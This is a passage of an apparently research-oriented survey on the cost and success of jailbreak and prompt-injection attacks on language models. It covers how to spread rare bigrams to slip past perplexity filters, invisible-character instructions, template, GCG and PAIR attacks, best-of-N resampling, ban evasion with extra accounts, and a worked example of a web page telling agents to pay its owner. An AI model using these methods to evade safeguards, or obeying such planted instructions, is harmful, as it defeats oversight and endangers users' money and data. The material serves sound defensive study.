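The team measured fluency by counting bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens, in a trillion tokens of text. The counts give P(b | a), the probability that token b follows token a, so anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt score badly. The team chose this method over a large language model because different models score the same text differently, and their scores don't show why a text did badly.

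The filter moves along the input with a window of eight tokens, which contains seven bigrams. The perplexity of a window is

PPL(x₁ … x₈) = (∏ᵢ₌₂⁸ 1 / P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁))^(1/7).

The input passes if no window scores above 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of real text.

Take a window in which all seven bigrams have a probability of 1 in 100. Its perplexity is (100⁷)^(1/7), or 100. If an attacker replaces two of them with bizarre pairs that have a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is

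(100⁵ × 10¹⁸)^(1/7) = (10²⁸)^(1/7) = 10,000,

and the window still passes. With three bizarre pairs it is

(100⁴ × 10²⁷)^(1/7) = (10³⁵)^(1/7) = 100,000,

and the window fails.

The filter therefore allows some gibberish if the attacker spreads it out. A 20-token suffix can contain six bizarre bigrams without having more than two in any seven consecutive bigrams. An automated search can stay within this limit by discarding every candidate that breaks it and keeping the best of the rest.

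Adapting to the filter reduced the attacks' success rates very little on the small open models in the comparison, which are now a few generations old. The most successful attack, a random search, combines a handwritten template with a suffix and keeps random changes to the suffix that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Its average success rate fell from 89% to 82%, and GCG's fell from 28% to 24%. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, stayed at 13%, as expected, because its prompts were already fluent.

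The least fluent attacks remained the most successful, even after Boreiko and colleagues forced them to be more fluent. They found that the effective attacks relied on rare bigrams, which either never occur in real text or are typical of sources such as Reddit and code collections.

These results are much better for the attacker than those of Jain and colleagues, who found that requiring fluency nearly ruined GCG. Much of the difference is probably due to how strict the filters were. Jain and colleagues' filters wrongly flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, while the bigram filter was set to reject only 0.1% of real text. If a provider handled ten million innocent messages a day, a 9% error rate would wrongly flag 900,000 of them, and a 0.1% rate would flag 10,000. A stricter filter can make unnatural attacks harder, but it also flags more ordinary users' messages. The bigram filter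 also checks only neighbouring tokens, so a passage can pass it and still make no sense as a whole.

A fluency filter is most useful against someone who copies a published suffix and can't modify it, and much less useful against someone who can rerun the search with the filter on. It doesn't stop handwritten jailbreaks, which Microsoft's red team considers far more widespread, so by the expected-harm standard it mostly prevents attacks that few people attempt.

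### Fluent attacks in 2026

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested perplexity filtering on 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord. They ran each prompt on six open-weight models and counted each result once for each of five filter settings, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Because the records all come from the same 100 prompts, the sample is smaller than 3,000 suggests. Still, the result agrees with what Alon and Kamfonas found three years earlier with 23 prompts.

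Pratap and colleagues found the same weakness in SmoothLLM, a defence that relies on GCG suffixes being fragile. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. In its original tests, changing 10% of the characters pushed GCG's success rate below 1%. But a few typos don't change the meaning of a role-playing story, and on the public jailbreaks the average success rate was 15% with SmoothLLM and 13% without any defence. For one model, Microsoft's Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the rate from 24% to 38%, perhaps because the typos disturbed the wording the model had learned to refuse.

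Automated attacks have also become more fluent. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes a method that replaces words in the request instead of adding a suffix. In the paper's tests, GCG and several other suffix attacks almost never succeeded against a windowed filter set to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts, while the word-replacement attack kept a substantial share of its success rate. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) presents another automated attack that produces coherent, low-perplexity prompts.

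Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested whether better statistical filters can catch fluent suffixes. They made the test deliberately hard by comparing 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five automated attacks, several of which aim for readable text, against 1,012 innocent prompts with a similar spread of perplexity. They then measured how often a filter scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random innocent prompt, where 50% is chance. Perplexity over the whole prompt achieved only 46% to 51% across six models, as expected when the two sets are matched on perplexity. The best windowed filter for each model achieved 77% to 91%, so even these fluent suffixes usually contained some odd stretches.

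Their own detector tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token as it processes the prompt. It compares each token's uncertainty with the typical level in the system prompt, which gives a score Z that is near zero for ordinary text. It then keeps a running total:

W = max(0, previous W + Z).

In ordinary text, high and low scores roughly cancel, so the running total keeps falling back to zero. If a suffix raises the average score to 0.5, the total climbs by about 10 over 20 tokens, even though no single token looks remarkable. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It reached 82% to 91%, beating the best windowed filter on four models, tying on one and losing on one. The gain seems to come from adding up small deviations, because a running total of ordinary improbability did even better on the one model where Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried it.

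The detector needs the model's token probabilities, which a provider has but an outside customer may not. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it only on suffixes in users' messages, and they acknowledge that attackers may learn to produce suffixes that disturb the model's uncertainty less. They also suggest using it to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety model that judges meaning. In simulated, mostly harmless traffic, this reduced calls to the safety model by 17% to 22%. However, a handwritten jailbreak that looks statistically ordinary could then skip the one check that might have caught it.

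Fluency is also easy to achieve in documents that an attacker plants for a system to retrieve. *Someone Hid It* (2026) altered documents to manipulate search systems that use language models. The changes raised every document's perplexity, but no altered document exceeded the collection's existing maximum, and most ranked outside the 100 highest of roughly 50,000 documents. Real collections contain plenty of strange text, so a slightly strange document does not stand out.

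Attackers used to have another reason to keep their inputs simple: elaborate jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. If this trend has continued, attackers now lose little answer quality by using a contorted input, as long as it gets past the filters.

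### Hidden characters

Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen, but language models still receive them as tokens. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built suffixes entirely from variation selectors, invisible characters that normally change how the preceding symbol looks. Suffixes found by random search jailbroke four older open models on 80% to 100% of requests, compared with at most 12% for the same requests without a suffix.

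People can't see these suffixes, but a program could detect them by counting variation selectors, since each suffix contains 800 or 1,200. It is also unclear whom the suffixes would deceive, because the forbidden request stays visible and a jailbreaker has no reader to hide the suffix from. Gao and colleagues tried the method on prompt injection too, with a 100% success rate on all four models. In their published example, though, the attacker's instruction is ordinary visible text, and only the suffix that strengthens it is hidden.

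Hiding the instruction itself would be more useful to an attacker. Invisible characters survive copying and pasting, which would suit attacks that travel in copied text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models obey instructions hidden this way. Each trial paired a visible trivia question with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. One encoding wrote each letter of the instruction as eight zero-width characters, and the other used an invisible copy of the basic alphabet. The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the newest was GPT-5.2.

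With no tools and no hint that anything was hidden, the models followed the invisible instruction at most 1.1% of the time. When Graves let them run Python code, the rate was 0% to 11%. It rose sharply when the system prompt also drew attention to the hidden characters, because the models could then write a short program to decode them. With both the tool and the hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in the invisible alphabet, while GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in zero-width characters but almost none in the invisible alphabet.

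An attacker who plants text in a web page normally cannot write the system prompt, so the low figures are the realistic ones for that attacker. The high figures could apply where an agent loads tool descriptions from third parties, since an attacker who writes one could include the hint. They also show that being able to run code can make an agent follow text it would otherwise ignore. However, the instructions only asked for a wrong trivia answer, and models may be more careful about sending money or deleting files.

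Graves also compared a plain hidden instruction with one that told the model to ignore everything before it. The blunter wording lowered the success rate from 32% to 24% on Claude Opus 4 and from 12% to 6% on GPT-5.2, but raised it from 44% to 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the text can't be sure that the blunter wording will help.

Hidden characters are easier to defend against than fluent text because software can remove them before the model receives the input. The software has to be selective, since emoji and some Indian scripts use zero-width characters legitimately. Graves recommends filtering out the specific patterns that the encodings produce.

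## Cost: what an attack consumes and when it pays

An attacker who can get past a filter still has to decide whether it is worth the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence is useful if it raises the attacker's costs.

### What an attacker pays for

Automated searches need computing power, and providers of commercial models charge for queries by the token. People spend hours writing and testing inputs. Providers ban accounts they catch misusing a model, and the attacker then has to set up or buy another. The provider or the police may also identify the attacker, which may matter most to someone planning a serious crime.

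Replacing banned accounts can cost an attacker more than the queries do. Suppose a jailbreaker needs 200 queries at 2 cents each, the provider bans each account after 50 queries, and a new account costs $5. The queries cost $4 and the accounts cost $20. If the provider bans each account after 10 queries instead, the accounts cost $100.

Some attackers don't risk losing an account. Nobody can ban a person who runs an open-weight model at home, and someone who plants an instruction in a web page needs no account with the model's provider.

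*Schneider on Security* lists funding, talent, time and organisational support as the resources that make an attacker dangerous, and adds that motivation can substitute for funding. A hobbyist who enjoys breaking models may not mind the hours it takes.

### Work factor

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor, and they compare it with the resources of a likely attacker. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords of four lower-case letters. Someone typing one every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million a second would need less than half a second. So a password that could be adequate when a system accepts only typed guesses could be useless when the system lets a computer make them.

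This calculation works when an attacker can do no better than try every possibility. Many protections fail in other ways, such as through a programming error, and nobody can predict how long finding one will take. Jailbreaks mostly work this way. The cost of the cheapest known jailbreak is only an upper limit on the cost of breaking the model, and it can drop suddenly if somebody posts a cheaper one.

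### Measuring cost in computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the work factor to jailbreaks. They measure an attack's computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion to process 250 tokens. Computing gradients adds about twice that many operations.

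Each attack can make up to ten attempts per request and stops as soon as the judge reports a success. The running count of operations includes those used by the target, the judge and any attacking model. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests answered so far against the average number of operations used per request.

Suppose each attempt takes 10 trillion operations, 30% of requests succeed on the first attempt, and another 30% succeed on the second. The success rate first reaches at least 50% after the second attempt, when it is 60%. Every request uses one attempt, and the 70% that fail use a second, so the attack takes an average of 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 trillion operations per request to reach 50% success.

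The team compared GCG, PAIR and a template attack that picks at random from eight wrappers, such as role-play personas and instructions not to refuse. These are the costs of reaching 50% success on 200 harmful requests, in trillions of operations:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example conversations | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
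| Tulu 3 8B, after training on preferred answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Templates were the cheapest attack on every model. Against the final version of Tulu 3, GCG cost about 20 times as much as templates and succeeded less often. After ten attempts, GCG had got answers to 54% of requests, compared with 90% for templates.

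Tulu 3 was hardest to break after its first stage of training, and the two later stages halved the cost of the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that the last stage, which rewards correct answers, may have made the model less likely to refuse. A developer who tested only the version from the second stage would have overestimated the safety of the released model.

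GCG used 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while the template attack used 2.8 times as much. The team concludes that size protects a model much better against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little. Some of this contrast comes from how they count compute. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and GCG runs the target on 128 candidates at every step, so its compute would rise steeply even if both models were equally easy to fool. The template attack runs the target only once per attempt. Against the smallest model, most of its compute goes to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and uses about the same compute whatever the target. If a person read the answers instead, the attack would not need that compute.

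Extra safety training made PAIR and template attacks on Qwen3 4B more expensive, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, possibly because the training used only attacks written in ordinary language. Templates remained the cheapest method, though they cost about 16% more than before. On the safety-trained model, template attacks cost about five times as much for harassment as for cybercrime, though help with cybercrime is probably worth more to an attacker.

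These attacks take little computing. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or about one to three minutes per request. PAIR and templates took 9 to 18 seconds per request. If a GPU costs $1 an hour to rent, GCG costs 1.5 to 5 cents per request, so the cost of computing rarely stops anyone from attacking a small open model.

The team also tested a transfer attack, running GCG on Qwen2.5 0.5B and trying the results on Qwen3 8B. The search needs only enough compute to run the smaller model, but the attack worked on just 15% of requests. Its success rate levelled off well before the budget ran out, so a longer search would probably not have helped much.

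### Why optimisation did better in another comparison

Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks under a fluency filter and found that optimised attacks did best. Their results don't really conflict with those of Ehghaghi and colleagues, because the attackers had different resources. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave GCG at most ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates per request. Boreiko and colleagues allowed it the usual 256,000, which is 200 times as many.

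Their most successful attack, the random search, also used a handwritten template and could take up to 100,000 steps to improve its suffix. It needed the target's token probabilities too, which a person pasting a template into a chat product doesn't have. The team did not test a template on its own, so we can't tell from their results how much of the success came from the search.

Against Llama 2 7B, the search used a median of about 34,000 trillion operations per request, more than a thousand times what templates needed to reach 50% success on the final Tulu 3. It succeeded on 90% of a sample of 50 requests, while PAIR succeeded on only 4% of the full set. A patient attacker targeting a resistant model might well choose the search, while someone who will take any model that complies would start with templates.

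The same experiment shows how a defence can raise an attacker's costs. The search succeeded 62% of the time with either the bigram filter or a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity, but it used a median of 52,000 trillion operations with the first and 234,000 trillion with the second. If a GPU rented at $1 an hour does 10 trillion useful operations a second, the attacker pays about $1.40 per request under the bigram filter and $6.50 under the Llama 2 filter.

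The second filter is better when judged by work factor. Boreiko and colleagues object that it gives a false sense of security, because researchers with limited computing may run out before they find attacks that exist. They have a point about testing, but a real attacker with limited computing may run out too. The filter delays attackers, and its developer should test it with far more computing than those attackers are likely to have.

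Counting operations also leaves out work that people did beforehand. Boreiko and colleagues note that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack requiring zero operations, although somebody spent time writing them. They think ready-made templates have limited value because developers are likely to patch them. Until they do, the writer's labour is spread over more uses as more people copy the text.

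### What automated conversations cost

Attacking larger models takes more resources, though still not many. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran an attack in which one language model opens up to six conversations with the target per request. It drops the unpromising ones and changes tactics in the rest, for up to five turns each. The attack stops when a judge gives an answer the maximum score for harm.

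Young tried 100 harmful requests on each of ten models, and the attack succeeded on 839 of the 1,000. The total bill was about $2,400, or $2.86 per success, not counting labour. The cost varied widely between models:

| Model | Successes out of 100 | Total queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 893 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 1,392 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 97 | 4,170 | 43 |
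| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42 | 8,658 | 206 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55 | 13,063 | 238 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 24,456 | 314 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73 | 24,301 | 333 |

Attacks succeeded least often against Kimi K2 Thinking, but each success against GPT-OSS 120B took about 60% more queries than one against Kimi. If every query cost the same, a success would cost about 22 cents against Mistral Large 3 and $8 against GPT-OSS 120B. An attacker could easily justify spending $8 on a working scam, but not on a rude poem.

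Kimi K2 Thinking is the version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before it answers. This reasoning cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 42% and raised the number of queries per success almost fivefold. The 42% success rate alone therefore understates how well the reasoning worked as a defence.

The totals include calls to the attacking model and the judge. About a third of the queries went to the target, and only those could lead its provider to ban the account. Against Mistral Large 3, 100 successes took 115 target queries, which leaves the provider few failed attempts to notice.

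The real cost per success may be somewhat higher, because Young used the same model, DeepSeek V3.1, as attacker and main judge. In a sample of 500 conversations, DeepSeek and a separate safety classifier labeled 106 differently. Only DeepSeek labeled the answer harmful in 74 of these, and only the classifier did in the other 32. If the classifier was right in all 106 cases, DeepSeek overstated the success rate by about eight percentage points.

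### When an attack pays

An attempt is worth making when

p × V > C,

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attempt. Many attacks also have a fixed cost F, such as the labour of writing a template. If an attacker makes n attempts, the condition becomes

n × (p × V − C) > F.

Someone who spends $2,000 worth of time on a jailbreak for a single answer comes out ahead only if that answer is worth more than $2,000. If the same jailbreak works on a thousand requests, each answer only has to be worth a little more than $2 plus the cost of the query.

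Planted instructions have almost no cost per attempt, because the victims' agents come to the page by themselves. Take an invented web page that tells agents to send its owner $50. Suppose 10,000 agents visit it and 0.2% of them obey, which is 20 agents. If 1% of those have any means of paying, the expected income is

10,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 × $50 = $10.

The page is profitable only if writing and hosting it cost less than $10, and an hour of labour would probably cost that much. But if half of the agents that obey it could make payments, the same page would bring in $500. Attacks like this could therefore become profitable just because more agents get access to money, even if the models are no easier to fool. Developers could prevent much of this by having users approve each payment.

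The attacker can also copy the page. A thousand copies, each with the same traffic, would bring in $10,000 even at the lower rate, but they would need ten million agent visits in total, which would be hard to attract.

V should be the gain over the attacker's next best option, which is often much less than the full value of the answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of 313 forbidden requests, all chosen so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This sensibly avoids publishing dangerous material, but it also means that a perfect jailbreak on this test saves an attacker at most about an hour of work.

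Some attackers break models for amusement or reputation, so V has little to do with money for them. A screenshot of the model misbehaving may be all they want.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

An attacker who wants to use a model's answer needs it to be correct. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 did respond, but its answers were generally empty or incoherent.

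They proposed a score that gives no credit for merely failing to refuse:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and a language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. An answer that is fully convincing but only half specific gets 0.75, and a refusal gets 0. On 1,361 responses that people had also labelled, this score was on average about 0.01 too high, while checking for stock refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 too high.

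Jailbreaks seem to make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. A bad answer might just be a partial refusal, so the team tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same thing happened when the team gave GPT-4o jailbroken versions of harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse.

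Attackers can get some of this quality back by trying more jailbreaks. The best single jailbreak scored about 0.74 on each of three models, but choosing the best of all the answers to each request raised the average to at least 0.95. However, an attacker would have to recognise the best answer, which is difficult for someone who needed help with the request.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the results. If A is the original model's accuracy and J is the accuracy of the jailbroken answers, the jailbreak tax is

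(A − J) / A.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Jailbreaking it with PAIR cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Jailbreaks that filled the prompt with examples of a model complying reduced accuracy very little. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all lost similar amounts.

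PAIR was one of the two best jailbreaks by Souly and colleagues' score but the worst in this test, probably because the two teams measured different things. Souly and colleagues' judge checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, which a wrong answer can be. PAIR also rewrites the request, which can easily change details that a mathematics problem depends on.

The rewriting can even remove the harm from a request. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, PAIR started with a request for help downloading files from a piracy site without getting caught. After nine rewrites, the request was about how to share open-source software efficiently. The model gave a helpful and harmless answer, which was scored as a success because the judge was given the rewritten request rather than the original. The PAIR costs in the table above may therefore be too low for an attacker who wants an answer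 to the original question.

The strongest of the newer models lose much less, as Zhu and colleagues found with Anthropic's Claude models. Nineteen of their 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. This seems to contradict what Nikolić and colleagues found about model size, but the attacks were different. None of the 28 jailbreaks uses a language model to rewrite the request, which caused the largest losses in the earlier study and can garble a question so that even a stronger model cannot recover it.

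The performance loss still depends on the task. Across the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested, jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8% on difficult science questions that need reasoning and by 12.0% on questions that mostly test memory. Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more.

Some ciphers got past Anthropic's filters on about half of requests or more, but reduced the model's performance by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for a string to put in front of the request, got past the filters 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. The string affects the filter but leaves the request itself unchanged, so the model can ignore the string and answer normally.

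Long tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues ran a non-refusing version of Opus 4.6 as an agent on a biology task, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. They suggest that small reasoning errors add up over many steps. An attacker who wants an agent to carry out a whole project may therefore get much less for the same effort than one who wants a single answer.

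## Query budget: how many attempts an attacker gets

An attacker who can pay for thousands of attempts may not get to make them. A provider may ban an account after a dozen suspicious messages, and someone who hides an instruction in an email may have one chance before the recipient notices. A published success rate is a good guide only if a real attacker would get about as many attempts as the test allowed.

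### Live targets, substitutes and crowds

The provider can watch attempts on a live target, but attackers can often do most of their searching for a working attack elsewhere, such as on a private copy of an open-weight model. If the model is closed, someone who wants to hijack another person's assistant can practise on their own account with the same product, where the provider can still see the attempts but the victim can't.

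An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and then use it on another, which is called a transfer attack. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search against gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and sent the 40 most harmful attacks unchanged to five closed models. The attacks worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates exclude any request on which the original search had failed. Against the OpenAI and Google models, an attacker could have made nearly all the failed attempts in private, on the open-weight model.

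When an attacker plants text on a web page, every agent that reads it is another attempt, and the result depends on how alike the agents are. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has an independent 1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect about 10 victims and is almost certain to get at least one. If they all run the same model and react identically, there may be a 1% chance that all 1,000 obey and a 99% chance that none do. Real agents probably fall in between, since their users ask for different things and their models answer with some randomness.

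### What limits attempts on a live product

Rate limits cap how many messages an account can send in a given time. At 40 messages an hour, 10,000 attempts would take one account 250 hours, or more than ten days. A patient attacker can wait that long, and an attacker with ten accounts needs about a day.

Attackers cannot simply wait out monitoring and bans. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider detects each failed attempt with probability d and bans the account immediately. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

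p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 1% and d at 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%. An attacker who could not be banned would eventually succeed. Five accounts would raise the chance to about 60%, so the risk depends heavily on what a new account costs.

Someone who plants an instruction has no account to lose but learns very little from each attempt. A jailbreaker sees every refusal and can change the wording. Someone who poisons a web page may find out when an agent obeys, for instance because it sends an email. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the text nearly worked, a filter removed it, or no agent read it.

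Feedback seems to affect which attacks people copy. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examined a game in which players attack each other's defences with prompt injections. Players used the same text on someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases when the attack had succeeded against them, and in 0.72% when it had failed. People who plant text on the web rarely see so clearly whether an attack worked.

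### Why one-attempt scores do not extrapolate

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. But success rates can vary between requests even when the average is 1%. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request would get answers to about 87% of the first half and none of the second, or about 43% of all requests.

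| Mix of requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Half succeed 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A developer who tested each request once would report 1% in all three cases. Even ten attempts barely distinguish the top two rows.

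When requests differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula overstates what repeated attempts achieve. Extra attempts on an easy request are mostly wasted, because an earlier one has usually succeeded. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same point about language models that get several tries at a reasoning problem.

Attackers who will accept an answer to any request have better odds than those who need one particular answer, because they can switch requests between attempts. If they pick a request at random for each attempt, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time in all three rows.

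The share of attempts that a defence blocks can be misleading for the same reason. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and compared two defences: a self-check, in which the model assesses a request and answers it in a single output, and a separate filter. The self-check blocked 99.8% of attempts and the filter 95.6%, yet the attacker got answers to more requests with the self-check (12) than with the filter (10). About 440 attempts got past the filter, but they were concentrated on those 10 requests, while the 20 or so that got past the self-check were spread across 12.

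False alarms by the judge also add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a judge that wrongly reports success for 1% of failed answers will do so at least once in 50 attempts about 40% of the time. Like Chouldechova and colleagues, they also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None of the 50 requests succeeded on a single attempt. After 100 attempts each, a check for refusal phrases counted all 50 as answered, a language model judge counted half, and the researchers' own informal reading found about 42%. Repeating a request does work on this old model, but much less often than the refusal-phrase check suggests.

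### What has to change between attempts

Another attempt helps an attacker only if something can change, such as the wording, the model's answer or the defence's decision. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same input can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Zhang and colleagues switched this randomness off and repeated their attack on Llama 3.1 8B. With no defence, the number of requests answered within 100 attempts fell only from 96 to 83. With the self-check, it fell from 59 to 16, because the randomness had let the safety decision vary between attempts as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check that gives the same verdict each time, though they did not measure how many harmless requests it would block.

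Attackers can still get around a fixed check by varying the text. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same text 100 times through a separate filter, the model answered 13 of the 100 requests. When they reworded the request on each attempt but kept the rest of the attack the same, it answered 57. An attacker who plants one fixed text on a web page therefore gains less from repeated visits than a jailbreaker does from repeated rewording, at least when a filter protects the agent.

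### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on repeated attempts. The team took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and randomly changed some of the spelling and capitalization while keeping each request readable. They sent variations of each request until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. The attack requires access only to the model's replies and doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones. The researchers used a language model to flag harmful answers, then checked every flagged answer by hand.

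The models tested are now old, but the attack succeeded far more often on them as the number of attempts grew. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request worked 0.6% of the time. Trying 100 variations of each request raised the success rate to 41%, and trying 10,000 raised it to 78%. On GPT-4o, the rate rose from 50% at 100 attempts to 89% at 10,000. It reached 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had refused every plain request.

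Most of the successes against the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts. Making 100 times as many did not quite double the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues found that the growth roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. Fitting this curve to the first 1,000 attempts predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions tended to be too low for the models that broke most often.

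A power law is surprising here, because the chance that every attempt on a given request fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains it by differences between requests. The easy ones break early, while those with tiny success probabilities take many more attempts. The paper shows that the average follows a power law only if there are enough of these very hard requests. Llama 3 8B had no such group, since every request broke within the budget, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law. At large budgets, the result therefore depends mostly on the hardest requests, which are the ones a small test measures least well.

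Many of the successes also depended on chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the text prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time. This doesn't matter to a jailbreaker, who already has the answer, but planted text has to work again on someone else's agent.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result from fewer attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) presents one such method. It assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. When α is small, many requests have success probabilities close to zero.

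The tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. For a larger budget N, the predicted success rate is

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α.

Suppose 70% of requests break within 100 attempts. The formula then predicts about 91% at 1,000 attempts if α is 0.5, and about 81% if α is 0.2. A larger α therefore means faster growth, although one sentence in the paper incorrectly states the opposite.

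Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, making 10,000 real attempts per request to measure the true success rates. Using only 100 attempts per request, they predicted success at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate directly, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail. For random spelling changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the simpler method predicted 77% and the Beta method 89%, while the true rate was 93%.

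The formula can also run in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate τ:

N ≈ n × ((1 − ASR(n)) / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

Feng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the Budget at τ, the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a success rate of τ. This is easy to compare with the number of attempts an attacker can make. Using 200 attempts per request, they estimated the budgets for 95% success in three cases as 466, 382 and 197. The true budgets were 484, 320 and 223.

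Those are short extrapolations, and longer ones could be very inaccurate. In the invented example, reaching 95% would take 3,600 attempts if α is 0.5 and 777,600 if it is 0.2. With α at 0.22, the estimate would drop to about 344,000. A developer who quotes a very large budget should therefore give a range.

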